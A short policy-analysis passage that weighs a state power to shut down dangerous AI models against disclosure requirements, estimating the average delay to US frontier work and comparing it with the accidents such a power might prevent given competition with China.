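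A power to shut down a dangerous model restricts developers more than disclosure does but less than a speed limit. If California used it once every ten years and each order stopped American frontier work for 30 days, the delay would average three days a year. That would be acceptable if China were behind. If China were level, disclosure and the shutdown power together would have to prevent more than a third of serious accidents to justify the delay. That would be difficult, but an order would normally stop only one company's model, so the actual delay would be smaller. Officials would also issue an order only when they had evidence of danger, and they would have much less evidence without incident reports.
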